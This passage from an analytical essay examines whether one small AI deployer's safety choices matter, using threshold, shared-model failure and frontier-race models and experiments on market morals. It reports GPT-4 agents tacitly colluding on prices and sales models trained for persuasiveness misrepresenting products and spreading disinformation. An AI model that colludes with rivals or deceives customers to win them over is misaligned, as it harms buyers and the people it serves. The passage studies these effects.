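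In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019), Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains contain buffers. In one of his examples, a man prints 20,000 T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if sales passed 18,000. One extra sale has almost no chance of crossing that threshold, so the expected effect of a purchase is close to zero, even though the man prints more than one shirt for every shirt he sells.

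Both arguments can be correct, depending on how far the system is from its threshold. Suppose 1,000 agencies each connect one AI agent to a booking network, each agent has an independent 5% chance of malfunctioning, and a collapse of the network would cost $1 billion. On average, 50 agents will malfunction.

| Malfunctions the network can survive | Chance of collapse | Value of making one agency's agent reliable |
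|---|---|---|
| 20 | nearly 100% | $25 |
| 50 | 46% | $2.9 million |
| 100 | nearly 0% | under 1 cent |

The network that survives only 20 malfunctions resembles the T-shirt business. The average loss per agency is $1 million, but one agency's reliability is worth $25 because the network will collapse anyway. In the network that survives 50, one agency's reliability is worth about six times its average share of the expected loss. Kagan's rule that an act is worth its average effect would greatly overstate the value of an agency's reliability in the first network and greatly understate it in the second.

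These figures assume that the malfunction rate is known to be exactly 5%. If the rate is equally likely to be anything from 1% to 10%, the number of malfunctions might range from about 10 to 100. One agency's reliability in the most fragile network would then be worth about $230,000 instead of $25. Budolfson's objection is therefore strongest when a firm has good evidence that the system is far from its threshold. A manufacturer with years of sales figures may have such evidence, but it's hard to see who would have comparable evidence about a new network of AI agents.

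Contagion also has a threshold. If each compromised agent compromises R others on average and R is less than one, a single failure leads to 1/(1 − R) failures in total, counting the first, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above one, an outbreak can spread through much of the population. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyse this threshold for interdependent AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They find that firms linked by contagion invest too little in prevention, and that the shortfall grows in proportion to how far a failure would spread. A small deployer in a closely connected network could therefore prevent much more harm than its own failure would cause directly. The paper uses illustrative numbers, so it does not show how close real networks are to the threshold.

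### When nobody reacts to a small firm

A firm's choice can also matter because others see it and respond. *When Are Agents Negligible?* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1995) examines a paradox about such responses. When people interact over time, a model with a finite number of people, however large, can have radically different equilibria from a model with a continuum of people.

Iijima and Oyama, in *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics*, give an example in which people choose whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing has a cost, and everyone benefits in proportion to the share of people who contribute. If newcomers can see exactly how many people contribute, and the cost is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which they contribute as long as everyone else does. One free rider then ends the cooperation, so each person's choice matters, however large the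 population. If newcomers see only an imprecise measure of the total, one free rider in a very large population hardly changes what they see. Each person can then ignore the effect of their own choice on others, and nobody contributes.

In Levine and Pesendorfer's setting, the paradox disappears if people observe actions with noise and the total noise does not shrink too quickly as the number of people grows. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) extends the result to one large player who can observe many small players separately. The small players still become negligible if there is noise and the number of actions available to the large player stays bounded. A model provider that offers every agency the same three plans nearly fits this description, but the provider in Tsoy's model does not, because it adjusts its safety spending to each customer's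 accident costs.

These theorems concern an act's influence on other people's behaviour, not its direct effect. The size of the population cancels out of the direct effect, as the number of firms did in Pinter's model. In Iijima and Oyama's example, each additional contributor always adds a total benefit of 1 to the group, and gives up less than ½ in the cases where cooperation was possible.

Large groups can still enforce cooperation if someone checks individual members. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, study a group of N players in which M players, chosen at random, have their results revealed each period. Cooperation is possible if

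(1 − δ) × N × log N / M

is small, where δ is the weight that players put on the next period relative to the present one. Doubling the number of firms therefore calls for slightly more than twice as many checks. Punishing everyone for one member's failure, as in a price war, works only under much more restrictive conditions. Sugaya and Wolitzky point to Quebec's maple syrup federation, which organises more than 7,000 producers. It monitors their individual sales, and rule-breakers can face fines and even lose their farms. Thousands of deployers could perhaps keep to a common safety standard in a similar way, but a general fear of a collapse in standards would probably not be enough.

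### Firms that fail together

Independence is a poor assumption for deployers that use the same model. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that firms building on the same few models share a dependency that none of them can see from its own position or remove through its own controls. If the provider changes the model, a service's answers can get worse while it keeps responding promptly, so the fault may be hard to notice.

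We can again use 1,000 deployers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, to compare fully independent failures with failures that all come from one shared model.

| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that more than 50 firms fail | nearly 0% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all firms fail | nearly 0% | 0.1% |

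When the total harm is the sum of each firm's harm, sharing a model does not change the expected total. When any one failure is enough to cause the loss, sharing makes the loss much less likely, because only one model can fail. Sharing is dangerous when a system can absorb a few failures but not many, or when firms act as one another's backup.

Choosing a different model is therefore a safety choice, though its effect depends on the same rules for combining risks. If one of the 1,000 deployers switches to an unrelated model that is equally reliable, the chance of at least one failure roughly doubles, to 0.2%. The chance that more than 50 firms fail does not change, since 999 still share the old model. But the chance that every firm fails drops from one in a thousand to one in a million. In a town with two clinics, using a different model at the second clinic would reduce the chance that patients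 have nowhere to go by the same amount.

A switch also makes the total loss less variable, which matters to an insurer or a government that must be able to cover a very bad year. If each firm's loss has variance σ² and any two losses have correlation ρ, the average loss per firm has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n,

which never falls below ρσ² however many firms there are. Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar floor for the worst losses in a population of agents that share a model. With 1,000 firms and a correlation of 0.2, one firm that moves to an unrelated model lowers the variance of the total loss by only 0.2%, but that is 400 times the variance of its own loss. Nagaraj and Lee add that a widely shared model attracts attackers, since the prize grows with the number of users while the cost of an attack may not. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove the floor and that regulators would have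 to limit dependence on any single model in advance.

This assumes that another model would fail in different cases, which may not be true. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested the assumption on more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. The 60% figure covers only cases where both models were wrong, so it is not the chance that two clinics fail together, but it suggests that one in a million is far too low. If the second model failed in 30% of the cases where the first did, the chance of both clinics failing would be 3 in 10,000, and the switch would have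 removed 70% of the shared risk instead of 99.9%. A deployer can estimate this overlap by running both models on its own past cases and counting how often they fail together.

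## Models of a few large developers, where each choice moves the others

When one deployer in a thousand switches models or tests its chatbot more thoroughly, the other 999 have little reason to notice. But the handful of companies that develop the most advanced AI are each large enough for the others to watch and respond to. Economists have modelled the race between them several times since 2025. These models cover developers of advanced AI, not businesses such as travel agencies that use it, and a disaster in them usually ruins every firm at once. They are relevant to small deployers mostly as a contrast, because they show what one firm's restraint can achieve when rivals react to it, and what conditions that reaction requires.

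The literature goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which models teams racing to build advanced AI first. In the model, precautions slow a team down, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster.

### When only the least careful developer counts

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, has N developers choose how loosely to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but nobody knows in advance how loose is too loose. If the loosest developer crosses the line, a catastrophe hits everyone. Let F(x) be the probability that a looseness of x is too much. If no catastrophe happens, developer i wins a prize with probability

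x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α),

where α measures how far a small technical advantage improves the odds. A catastrophe costs each developer 1, and the prize is worth v_i to developer i, so its expected payoff is

(1 − F(x_max)) × (its chance of winning) × v_i − F(x_max).

The risk depends only on x_max, the loosest choice anyone makes. A developer that is stricter than the loosest one could therefore relax its restrictions and win more often without adding any risk. So in any equilibrium where developers don't randomise, they all choose the same level, even if some value winning far more than others. The developer that values winning most determines how strict this common level can be, because it has the strongest incentive to choose a looser one. It is also always an equilibrium for everyone to be completely reckless, though Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium.

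This means that if one developer tightens its restrictions while its rivals keep theirs, it wins less often and the risk does not fall. In Cournot's linear model, by contrast, even a firm with 99 rivals reduced harm slightly by selling less.

The result changes if a developer can publicly bind itself before the others choose. Polborn does not work out this case, but it can be calculated from the payoffs in the paper's numerical example. In that example, the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, α is 3, and risk rises in proportion to looseness. With two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7%. If one commits to being half as loose, the other can keep a comfortable lead at less risk, so it tightens too, and the chance falls to about 4.9%, but the developer that committed ends up worse off. With three developers, the chance starts at 6.1%, and the same commitment by one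 of them raises it to about 6.7%, because the other two now face something close to a two-way contest, where developers are most reckless in this model.

### Racing towards a bad outcome

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they shift those resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

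Above a critical number of firms, they go on racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that achieves it. A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose a successful winner gains V, and a disaster, which has probability d, costs every firm D no matter who caused it. Winning is then worth

(1 − d)V − dD,

while losing to an equally careless rival is worth −dD. Winning is negative once d exceeds V/(V + D), but it always beats losing. If V is 100 and D is 300, the cutoff is 25%. At a 30% chance of disaster, winning is worth −20 and losing is worth −90. All the firms would prefer that nobody built the technology, but if one of them expects the others to build it anyway, it does better by racing. As Dziuda puts it in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, firms "may as well participate and hope to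 be the one that wins".

The loss dD appears in both expressions, so it drops out of the comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports the same cancellation in a model of when to deploy. In that model, a shared catastrophe enters every player's payoff, so making it worse does not deter any of them.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and it also increases the risk of disaster if the number of firms is above the critical number. Below that number, extra resources can reduce the risk, because each firm has enough for safety work as well as speed. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry.

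### Whether more developers mean more risk

In Polborn's earlier model, the number of firms has the opposite effect. Two is the worst number, and each additional developer makes the others more careful, provided that none values the prize more than it fears the catastrophe. This is because a small advantage is less likely to win the prize when there are more competitors, while a catastrophe remains about as bad for each developer.

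Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a third version, in which every lab keeps its own computing power as others join. Each lab chooses how much of that power to put into making its models more capable. Faster research improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole race, by at least

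Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the labs' combined value. The first term contains N because each lab accounts for only 1/N of the industry's hazard. The second comes from the chance to take the prize from N − 1 rivals. Under a common rule that maximised their joint value, the labs would accept the delay for a reduction of r, since one of them wins the prize at any speed. With three labs, the threshold is 8.3% for a lab deciding alone and 0.25% under the common rule.

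| Developers | Chance of catastrophe in Polborn's example | Chance of catastrophe in Gan's example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 53% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 75% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 81% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 81% |

The first column allows for large deviations as well as small ones. Polborn's own formula considers only small ones, which makes four or five developers look slightly safer than they are. Only the directions can be compared across the columns. Gan's levels are illustrative. They start from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a full-speed race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

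The two models disagree largely because they combine risks differently. In Polborn's model, only the loosest technology matters, so a newcomer adds no danger unless its technology is looser than everyone else's, whereas in Gan's, every lab is a separate place where a catastrophe can start. When Gan holds the hazard per lab constant as labs join, labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case from one lab to five.

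### What one lab's restraint achieves

In Gan's model, three racing labs each put 50% of their computing power into capability research, the dangerous period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule would cut each lab's share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one lab cuts its share this far, the other two reduce theirs to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Unilateral restraint therefore achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

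Most of the benefit comes from the lab's own restraint. By Gan's formula for the total hazard, the chance would fall to about 61% even if the other labs changed nothing, because the restrained lab had been responsible for a third of the danger. The other labs' reaction accounts for only the last four percentage points of the drop. UChicago Harris is more optimistic about how rivals react. It reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

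Rivals don't always slow down, though. When one lab holds back, each of the others has a better chance of winning. This gives it more to protect, but it can also make extra speed more rewarding. Gan finds that when all labs start out alike, rivals answer a small slowdown by slowing only if the ratio of the prize to the value each lab keeps without winning is greater than

N(N − 2).

With two labs, the rival always slows in response to restraint, however small the prize. With three labs, rivals slow only if the prize is more than three times the value a lab keeps anyway, and with ten, only if it is more than 80 times that value. In a crowded field, rivals would therefore probably speed up in response to restraint, though each would react very little to any one lab.

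Labs can also undo part of a safety requirement by going faster. If every lab in Gan's example had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety requirement would leave a risk of 4%.

### Waiting for a rival to take the risk

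*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) has the model closest to a deployer's decision. Two firms each choose whether to release a product now or test it privately and decide later. A firm profits if its product is safe, but faces liability and withdraws the product if it is unsafe. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market if its rival joins later. Because the two products may use similar technology, a fault in one can make a fault in the other more likely.

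Similarity can push firms into releasing too early. Suppose that tests are perfect, each product has a 52% chance of being unsafe, and a monopolist earns 1 per period from a safe product and pays 1 for an unsafe one. Releasing before testing then loses 0.04 on average, so the firms would earn most in total if both waited. But a firm that goes first gains an advantage later if both products turn out to be safe. If it would keep 60% of the market, this advantage is worth 0.1 times the chance that both are safe:

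- With unrelated products, the chance is 23% and the advantage is worth 0.023. A firm waits if it expects its rival to wait. If it expects its rival to release, it does so too, because the two would split the early loss and its own half is only 0.02.
- With identical products, the chance is 48% and the advantage is worth 0.048. This exceeds the whole early loss, so both firms release untested products whatever they expect of each other.

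Similarity can also have the opposite effect, because one firm's release shows the other whether its own product is safe. Suppose the products are identical, the chance of a fault is 60%, and tests detect only three quarters of faults. Over two periods, a firm that goes first alone expects to earn 0.04, while the firm that watches expects 0.16. If both wait and rely on their tests, each expects about 0.07. Their combined profit would be highest if one firm went first, but neither does, because it would expect to earn less than if both waited.

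Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, judged by the firms' joint profit. But they find that when an unsafe product would do great harm to society, it is generally best for the public if both firms wait.

Travel agencies that use the same model have nearly identical products in this sense. An agency probably gains little from launching a chatbot a few months before its competitors, so it may be more tempted to let somebody else go first than to launch early. If the others can see the results, a careful trial by one small agency could help thousands of firms, though the agency itself would receive almost none of the benefit.

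### Pausing as long as the other firm pauses

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study when two profit-maximising firms would slow development without government rules. Each firm continuously chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, less than 1. Whenever the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's. Since a is larger than b, both firms gain when they advance together.

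Firms that pace themselves develop only as fast as safety does, and pause if they are ahead of it. If one firm leads, it waits for the other to catch up. When the yearly risk of disaster is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, the conditions are simple:

- Pacing can be an equilibrium if λ ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).
- Racing can be an equilibrium if λ ≤ (1 − g)a.

The right-hand side of the first condition is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of pacing. The right-hand side of the second is the profit growth a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. This second amount is larger, so both outcomes are possible for some range of risks.

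In an example with invented numbers, a is 0.2, b is 0.15, g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 25% a year. Both firms pacing and both firms racing are then possible outcomes when the risk is between 2.5% and 10% a year. At a risk of 5%, a firm is worth 4.44 times its current annual profit if both pace and 4.00 times if both race. Each firm prefers that both pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. Below 2.5%, the firms don't pace forever in any equilibrium, because each would gain by racing whatever the other did.

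Greater danger therefore encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it has no effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The results differ because a firm that abandons restraint in their model pushes capability further ahead of safety, which raises its own chance of ruin. But if capability is already far ahead of safety at the start, the firms lose too much by waiting, so they keep racing.

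One way to sustain the pause is a rule that each firm follows: pace as long as the other has always paced, and race forever after any departure. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival knows nothing about it. In the example, with a delay of L years, a firm that secretly breaks away is worth

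5.71 − 1.71e^(−0.175L)

times its profit at the time its first faster models come out. With no delay this is 4.00, so cheating does not pay. It reaches the 4.44 from pacing at a delay of 1.7 years, and at three years it is 4.70, so the pause collapses. A firm can therefore benefit from letting outsiders report on its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an evaluator such as METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced AI, working inside the company. Above a risk of 10% a year, the pause can survive any delay.

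### Conditional restraint among many firms

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, but the same rule could restrain a hundred if everyone saw each departure immediately. But one departure, or one false alarm, ends the pause for all of them. Suppose each firm has an independent 5% chance per year of breaking away or of doing something the others mistake for breaking away. A pause then has a 90% chance of lasting the year with two firms, 60% with ten, and 0.6% with a hundred. Small firms are also harder to observe, and noise can completely hide a single firm's conduct, as in the theorems on negligible players.

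Among deployers, the threat of retaliation may also not be believable. A developer that neglects safety to move faster can endanger all its competitors, and they may lose the market if they don't respond. But a travel agency that skips testing mostly harms its own customers. Its competitors would gain nothing by dropping their own tests in reply, and they might lose customers or face more claims. The agency knows this, so the threat gives it no reason to test.

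## Experiments on whether people and AI agents behave worse when they can be replaced

The firms in the models so far care only about money. Real owners and employees often dislike harming people, and an agency might test its chatbot for that reason even if the testing never pays for itself. But someone who cares about harm can still make the replacement excuse, "if I don't do it, someone else will". If rivals would mislead the same customers anyway, an honest agency seems to lose money without helping anyone.

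### When competition leaves conduct unchanged

*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) gives examples of the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, from arms sellers, doctors who overprescribe opioids, and farmers who say that if they gave up cages, the country would import meat produced more cruelly. The excuse applies only if the supplier cares about harm and judges acts by their consequences, and buyers reward bad conduct. Some buyers reward it because they gain from it, like a patient who wants a false medical certificate, and others because advertising has misled them. Similarly, a chatbot that exaggerates what a tour includes will probably sell more tours than an honest one.

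Dewatripont and Tirole prove that under certain conditions tougher competition makes no difference to how such suppliers behave, although many people believe it makes them behave worse. Suppose that exaggeration would make customers willing to pay $2 more for a tour but would do each of them $5 of harm, and that the agency's owner counts a dollar of harm to a customer as 50 cents of her own. If her chatbot stays honest and she charges $2 less, she keeps the same customers. She gives up $2 on each but spares each one $5 of harm, which is worth $2.50 to her, so she stays honest. The number of rivals doesn't affect this comparison. An owner who counted the harm at less than 40 cents on the dollar would exaggerate even with no rivals.

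In the general version, a supplier chooses the level of conduct a at which

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

Here W is the benefit to others from each unit sold, α is the weight the supplier puts on that benefit, c is the cost per unit, and φ is the amount by which better conduct reduces what buyers will pay. Demand does not appear in the condition. With stronger competition, an honest firm loses more customers at a given price, but its profit margin is also smaller, so it loses less profit on each one. The two effects cancel if the supplier values harm in proportion to the units it sells, can change its price freely, and pays for better conduct by the unit. The result also holds in Cournot's model, and it doesn't depend on whether the supplier cares about harm across the whole market or only in its own part of it.

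AI deployers often don't meet the last of these conditions because, as in Tsoy's model, safety work costs the same however many customers a firm serves. In the original agency example, testing cost $3,000 and prevented an average of $4 of harm per customer, so an owner who counts that harm at half its value would pay for testing only if she had more than 1,500 customers. Competition that divides the same customers among more agencies would therefore make her less careful.

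Competition also affects conduct when prices are fixed. Suppose a booking platform sets the price, the agency earns $20 on each of 1,000 customers, and its rivals all exaggerate. If being honest would lose it 50 customers, the owner gives up $1,000 and spares the other 950 customers $4,750 in harm. She values that at half the amount, $2,375, so she stays honest. If customers switch more readily and 400 would leave, honesty costs her $8,000 and prevents harm she values at only $1,500, so she exaggerates too. If customers prefer honest firms and can recognise them, stronger competition at a fixed price improves conduct instead.

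A very ethical supplier also has to break even. An agency with a margin of $20 can afford to give up $2 a booking to be honest. If less scrupulous rivals push the margin down to $1, giving up the same $2 means losing $1 on every booking. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when buyers reward bad conduct and competition becomes very intense, every supplier, including non-profits, ends up behaving like the least ethical profit-seeking firm. The careful firm in the hundred-firm Cournot market closed because of the same squeeze on margins.

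*The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) gives this problem more weight, arguing that competition tends to replace highly ethical suppliers with less ethical ones. The disagreement here is mostly about emphasis, since Dewatripont and Tirole themselves want to shield such suppliers from intense competition. The critique's other, broader objection is that markets transmit moral values imperfectly, so they produce too little moral conduct even when highly ethical suppliers are present.

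An earlier result appears to contradict Dewatripont and Tirole's. As they explain, in 2015 the economist Joel Sobel identified conditions under which traders in a large anonymous market act exactly as selfish people would, whatever they value. Sobel's traders can affect other people only through the price and the quantities they trade. That influence disappears as the market grows, so traders who care about others can't act on that concern. Dewatripont and Tirole's supplier can also change how much harm each unit does, however large the market is. Sobel's argument therefore applies to an agency's choice to turn customers away, but not to its choice to correct its chatbot for the customers it keeps.

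### Money or a mouse

*Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) reports the best-known experiment on markets and morals. Participants in Bonn chose between money and the life of a laboratory mouse. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, and the experimenters bought and looked after the survivors. Among people who decided alone, 46% took €10 and let the mouse die. In the market versions, a seller and a buyer bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In a market with nine sellers and seven buyers, 76% of sellers accepted €10 or less, according to Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*.

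A seller in that market could tell herself that refusing was pointless, because with only seven buyers, two sellers could refuse and seven mice could still die. But Falk and Szech also ran a market with one seller and one buyer, where a refusal always saved the mouse. Sellers there were also significantly more willing than people who decided alone to let a mouse die for €10 or less, and replacement cannot explain that difference.

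Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, also doubted that the market explained the difference between Falk and Szech's traders and lone deciders. The lone deciders chose once, while the traders played ten rounds, and a seller counted as willing if her lowest price in any round was €10 or less. A seller with an independent 10% chance of going that low in each round would therefore have a 65% chance of being counted as willing.

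Bartling and colleagues therefore varied the market and the repetition separately. In Zurich, 604 people took part in four conditions: a market or an individual decision, each played for one round or ten. Participants chose between up to 20 Swiss francs, shared with another participant, and a donation of 60 francs that would pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Comparing a single individual decision with ten rounds of trading reproduced the original gap. The other two conditions showed that repetition caused it, not the market. Participants can't have thought the choice was morally neutral, because 61 of 62 people in a separate group expected most others to call taking the money inappropriate.

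This result removes much of the evidence that markets corrupt people, but it provides little evidence about replacement, because Bartling and colleagues always put people in pairs and did not rerun the larger market, the only one where another seller could step in. The effect of repetition could still matter for deployers, which make similar choices every week, but it would apply equally to a firm with no competitors.

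### When one refusal may not be enough

Falk, Neuber and Szech tested the reasoning more directly in 2020. As Dewatripont and Tirole describe it, some participants again chose alone between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. Others decided in groups of eight, where giving up the money helped only if the other seven gave it up too. Many more people in the groups kept the €10.

Those people may have cared just as much about mice. In the 2013 experiment, 54% of people deciding alone refused the money. If each of the seven others refuses at that rate, the chance that all seven refuse is about 1.3%. Someone who would give up €10 to save a mouse for certain may reasonably keep the money when giving it up will almost certainly achieve nothing. Dewatripont and Tirole therefore read the result as evidence that people judge such acts by their consequences.

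The group of eight is structured like a market where any one failure causes the whole loss. If a deployer's owner believes that AI risk works this way and that other firms are careless, they might well give up on safety. Giving up would be a mistake if the harms from each firm add up, as they do with bad travel advice.

Voting experiments appear to conflict with this result. Dewatripont and Tirole cite a 2014 study by Kamenica and Egan Brad, in which the chance of casting the deciding vote hardly affected how people traded self-interest against ethics. The results probably differ because a vote against one's own interest costs money only if it decides the election, so a small chance of deciding it reduces the expected cost and the expected benefit together. In the mouse experiment, people gave up the €10 for certain. A deployer also pays for its testing whether or not the testing changes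 anything, so its position is closer to that of the group of eight.

### Paying to avoid harm, and the force of norms

In laboratory markets run by Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), sellers set a price and chose between a cheap product that harmed a third party outside the market and a costlier one that did not. Dewatripont and Tirole report that the costlier product did not disappear, which suggests that replacement had not driven everyone towards the cheap one. They also report that more competition did not reduce people's concern for the third party. In an interview published by the University of Zurich, Bartling puts the harmless product's usual market share at nearly 50% in Switzerland and lower in China. Its share in China also rose to nearly half when participants could first discuss the side effects with one another.

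Competition did not change conduct in these markets, but being in a group made it worse in the mouse experiment. One explanation, from Dewatripont and Tirole's theory, is that the sellers in the 2015 markets could adjust their prices, whereas the groups of eight could change only their conduct. But the experiments differ in many other ways, including who suffers the harm and whether one person's restraint can prevent it, so the comparison only weakly supports the theory.

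The discussions in China suggest that norms also matter, and Bartling and Özdemir (2023) studied this directly. They found, in Dewatripont and Tirole's summary, that the replacement effect is weaker where there is a strong social norm. Few people would accept "someone else would have robbed him" as a defence. Norms about how thoroughly to test a chatbot are much less settled, so the excuse that someone else would have done the same probably carries more weight among deployers.

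These experiments show that some people will pay to avoid harming others, but are less willing to when paying is unlikely to prevent the harm. They are weak evidence of how much a firm would pay. The participants spent a few euros or francs of experimental money, could not go bankrupt, and had no shareholders or managers to answer to. In the Swiss markets, buyers could also tell which product was harmless, whereas a traveller usually cannot tell which travel agency has tested its chatbot.

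### AI agents in a Cournot market

Firms increasingly let AI agents make decisions, and an agent may respond to rivals differently from a person. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had language models run the firms in a simulated market. Over 300 rounds, each agent chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs. It saw its own past decisions, total production, the price and its own profit. Most of the experiments were run with GPT-4 between August 2024 and March 2025, so the agents were much weaker than current ones.

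GPT-4 settled on the Nash output when its opponent always played that output or played a best response, meaning the most profitable output given what others had produced in the previous round. When two GPT-4 agents faced each other, both held back production and the price averaged 10% to more than 80% above the Nash level, even though they couldn't communicate and hadn't been told to cooperate.

Deshpande and Jacobson then tried larger markets with firms of different sizes. The six-firm market had shares of 31.4%, 20.2%, 16.9%, 14.5%, 12.5% and 4.6%.

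| Who runs the six firms | Average price compared with the Nash level | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | up to 15% higher | 3 |
| A best-response rule runs the largest firm | within 5% above | 2 |
| Best-response rules run the two largest firms | about equal | 2 |

This measures price, which is a poor stand-in for safety. Price in this market is inversely proportional to total output, so when the price is 15% above the Nash level, firms sell 13% less. If every unit did the same harm, total harm would also be 13% lower, and the intervention that restores competitive prices would undo that reduction.

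The experiment is more useful as evidence about which firms matter. When the largest firm stopped holding back, the language models running the other firms followed, moving closer to their own Nash output. In a similar five-firm market, the smallest firm, with a 5% share, sold more than its Nash output while the others sold less than theirs, and it earned over twice its Nash profit. It replaced part of the output the others withheld, and Deshpande and Jacobson suggest that it was too small for this to disrupt their restraint.

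However, they never had the smallest firm alone play its best response, so they did not compare a large firm's influence with a small one's. Their equations suggest that size alone may not explain the result. Suppose all five firms sold 15% less than their Nash output, which would put the price 18% above the Nash level. If any one of them then switched to its most profitable output, the price would fall to 8.5% above the Nash level. That figure is the same for every firm because unit costs stay constant as a firm grows. The smallest firm would have to nearly triple its sales to do this, while the largest would have to expand by only about a quarter. A small firm in this model therefore has little influence only if it doesn't expand that far or if the others don't respond when it does.

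### Models trained to win customers

A deployer can also change its AI's conduct by training it to sell. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. For each of 1,024 electronics products, a model wrote two sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities picked the pitch they preferred, and the model learned from the winner. The paper repeated this with campaign statements for voters and social media posts for readers. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after this version of the training.

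| Problem flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

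Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models were instructed to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

Some of the percentage increases are small in absolute terms. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 189%, which is about three extra posts in a hundred. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14%, or about three extra pitches in a thousand. A few in a thousand can still mislead many people when a popular chatbot writes the pitches. Performance and misconduct also did not always rise together. Llama's posts became more engaging while their disinformation fell by more than a quarter, and Qwen misrepresented products more often even though its sales hardly improved.

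El and Zou's experiment shows what can happen when a firm selects its AI's messages for persuasiveness. They call the pattern a race to the bottom, but every contest had two messages, so the results cannot show whether a firm with a hundred rivals would select more strongly for persuasiveness than a firm with one. The simulated customers also saw no prices, so a model could win them over only by changing what it said. In Dewatripont and Tirole's theory, that is one of the cases where competition for easily influenced buyers makes conduct worse.

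### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

People also behave worse in groups because of diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that someone else will prevent a harm. People who use the replacement excuse assume instead that someone else would do the harm anyway. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents that were all copies of the same Claude model.

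In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and an untreated case of sepsis was fatal. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 a patient on average. They could not meet both targets with the data they had, so they had to decide how much safety to give up. Either a single agent did all the work, or a project manager divided it among eight programmers.

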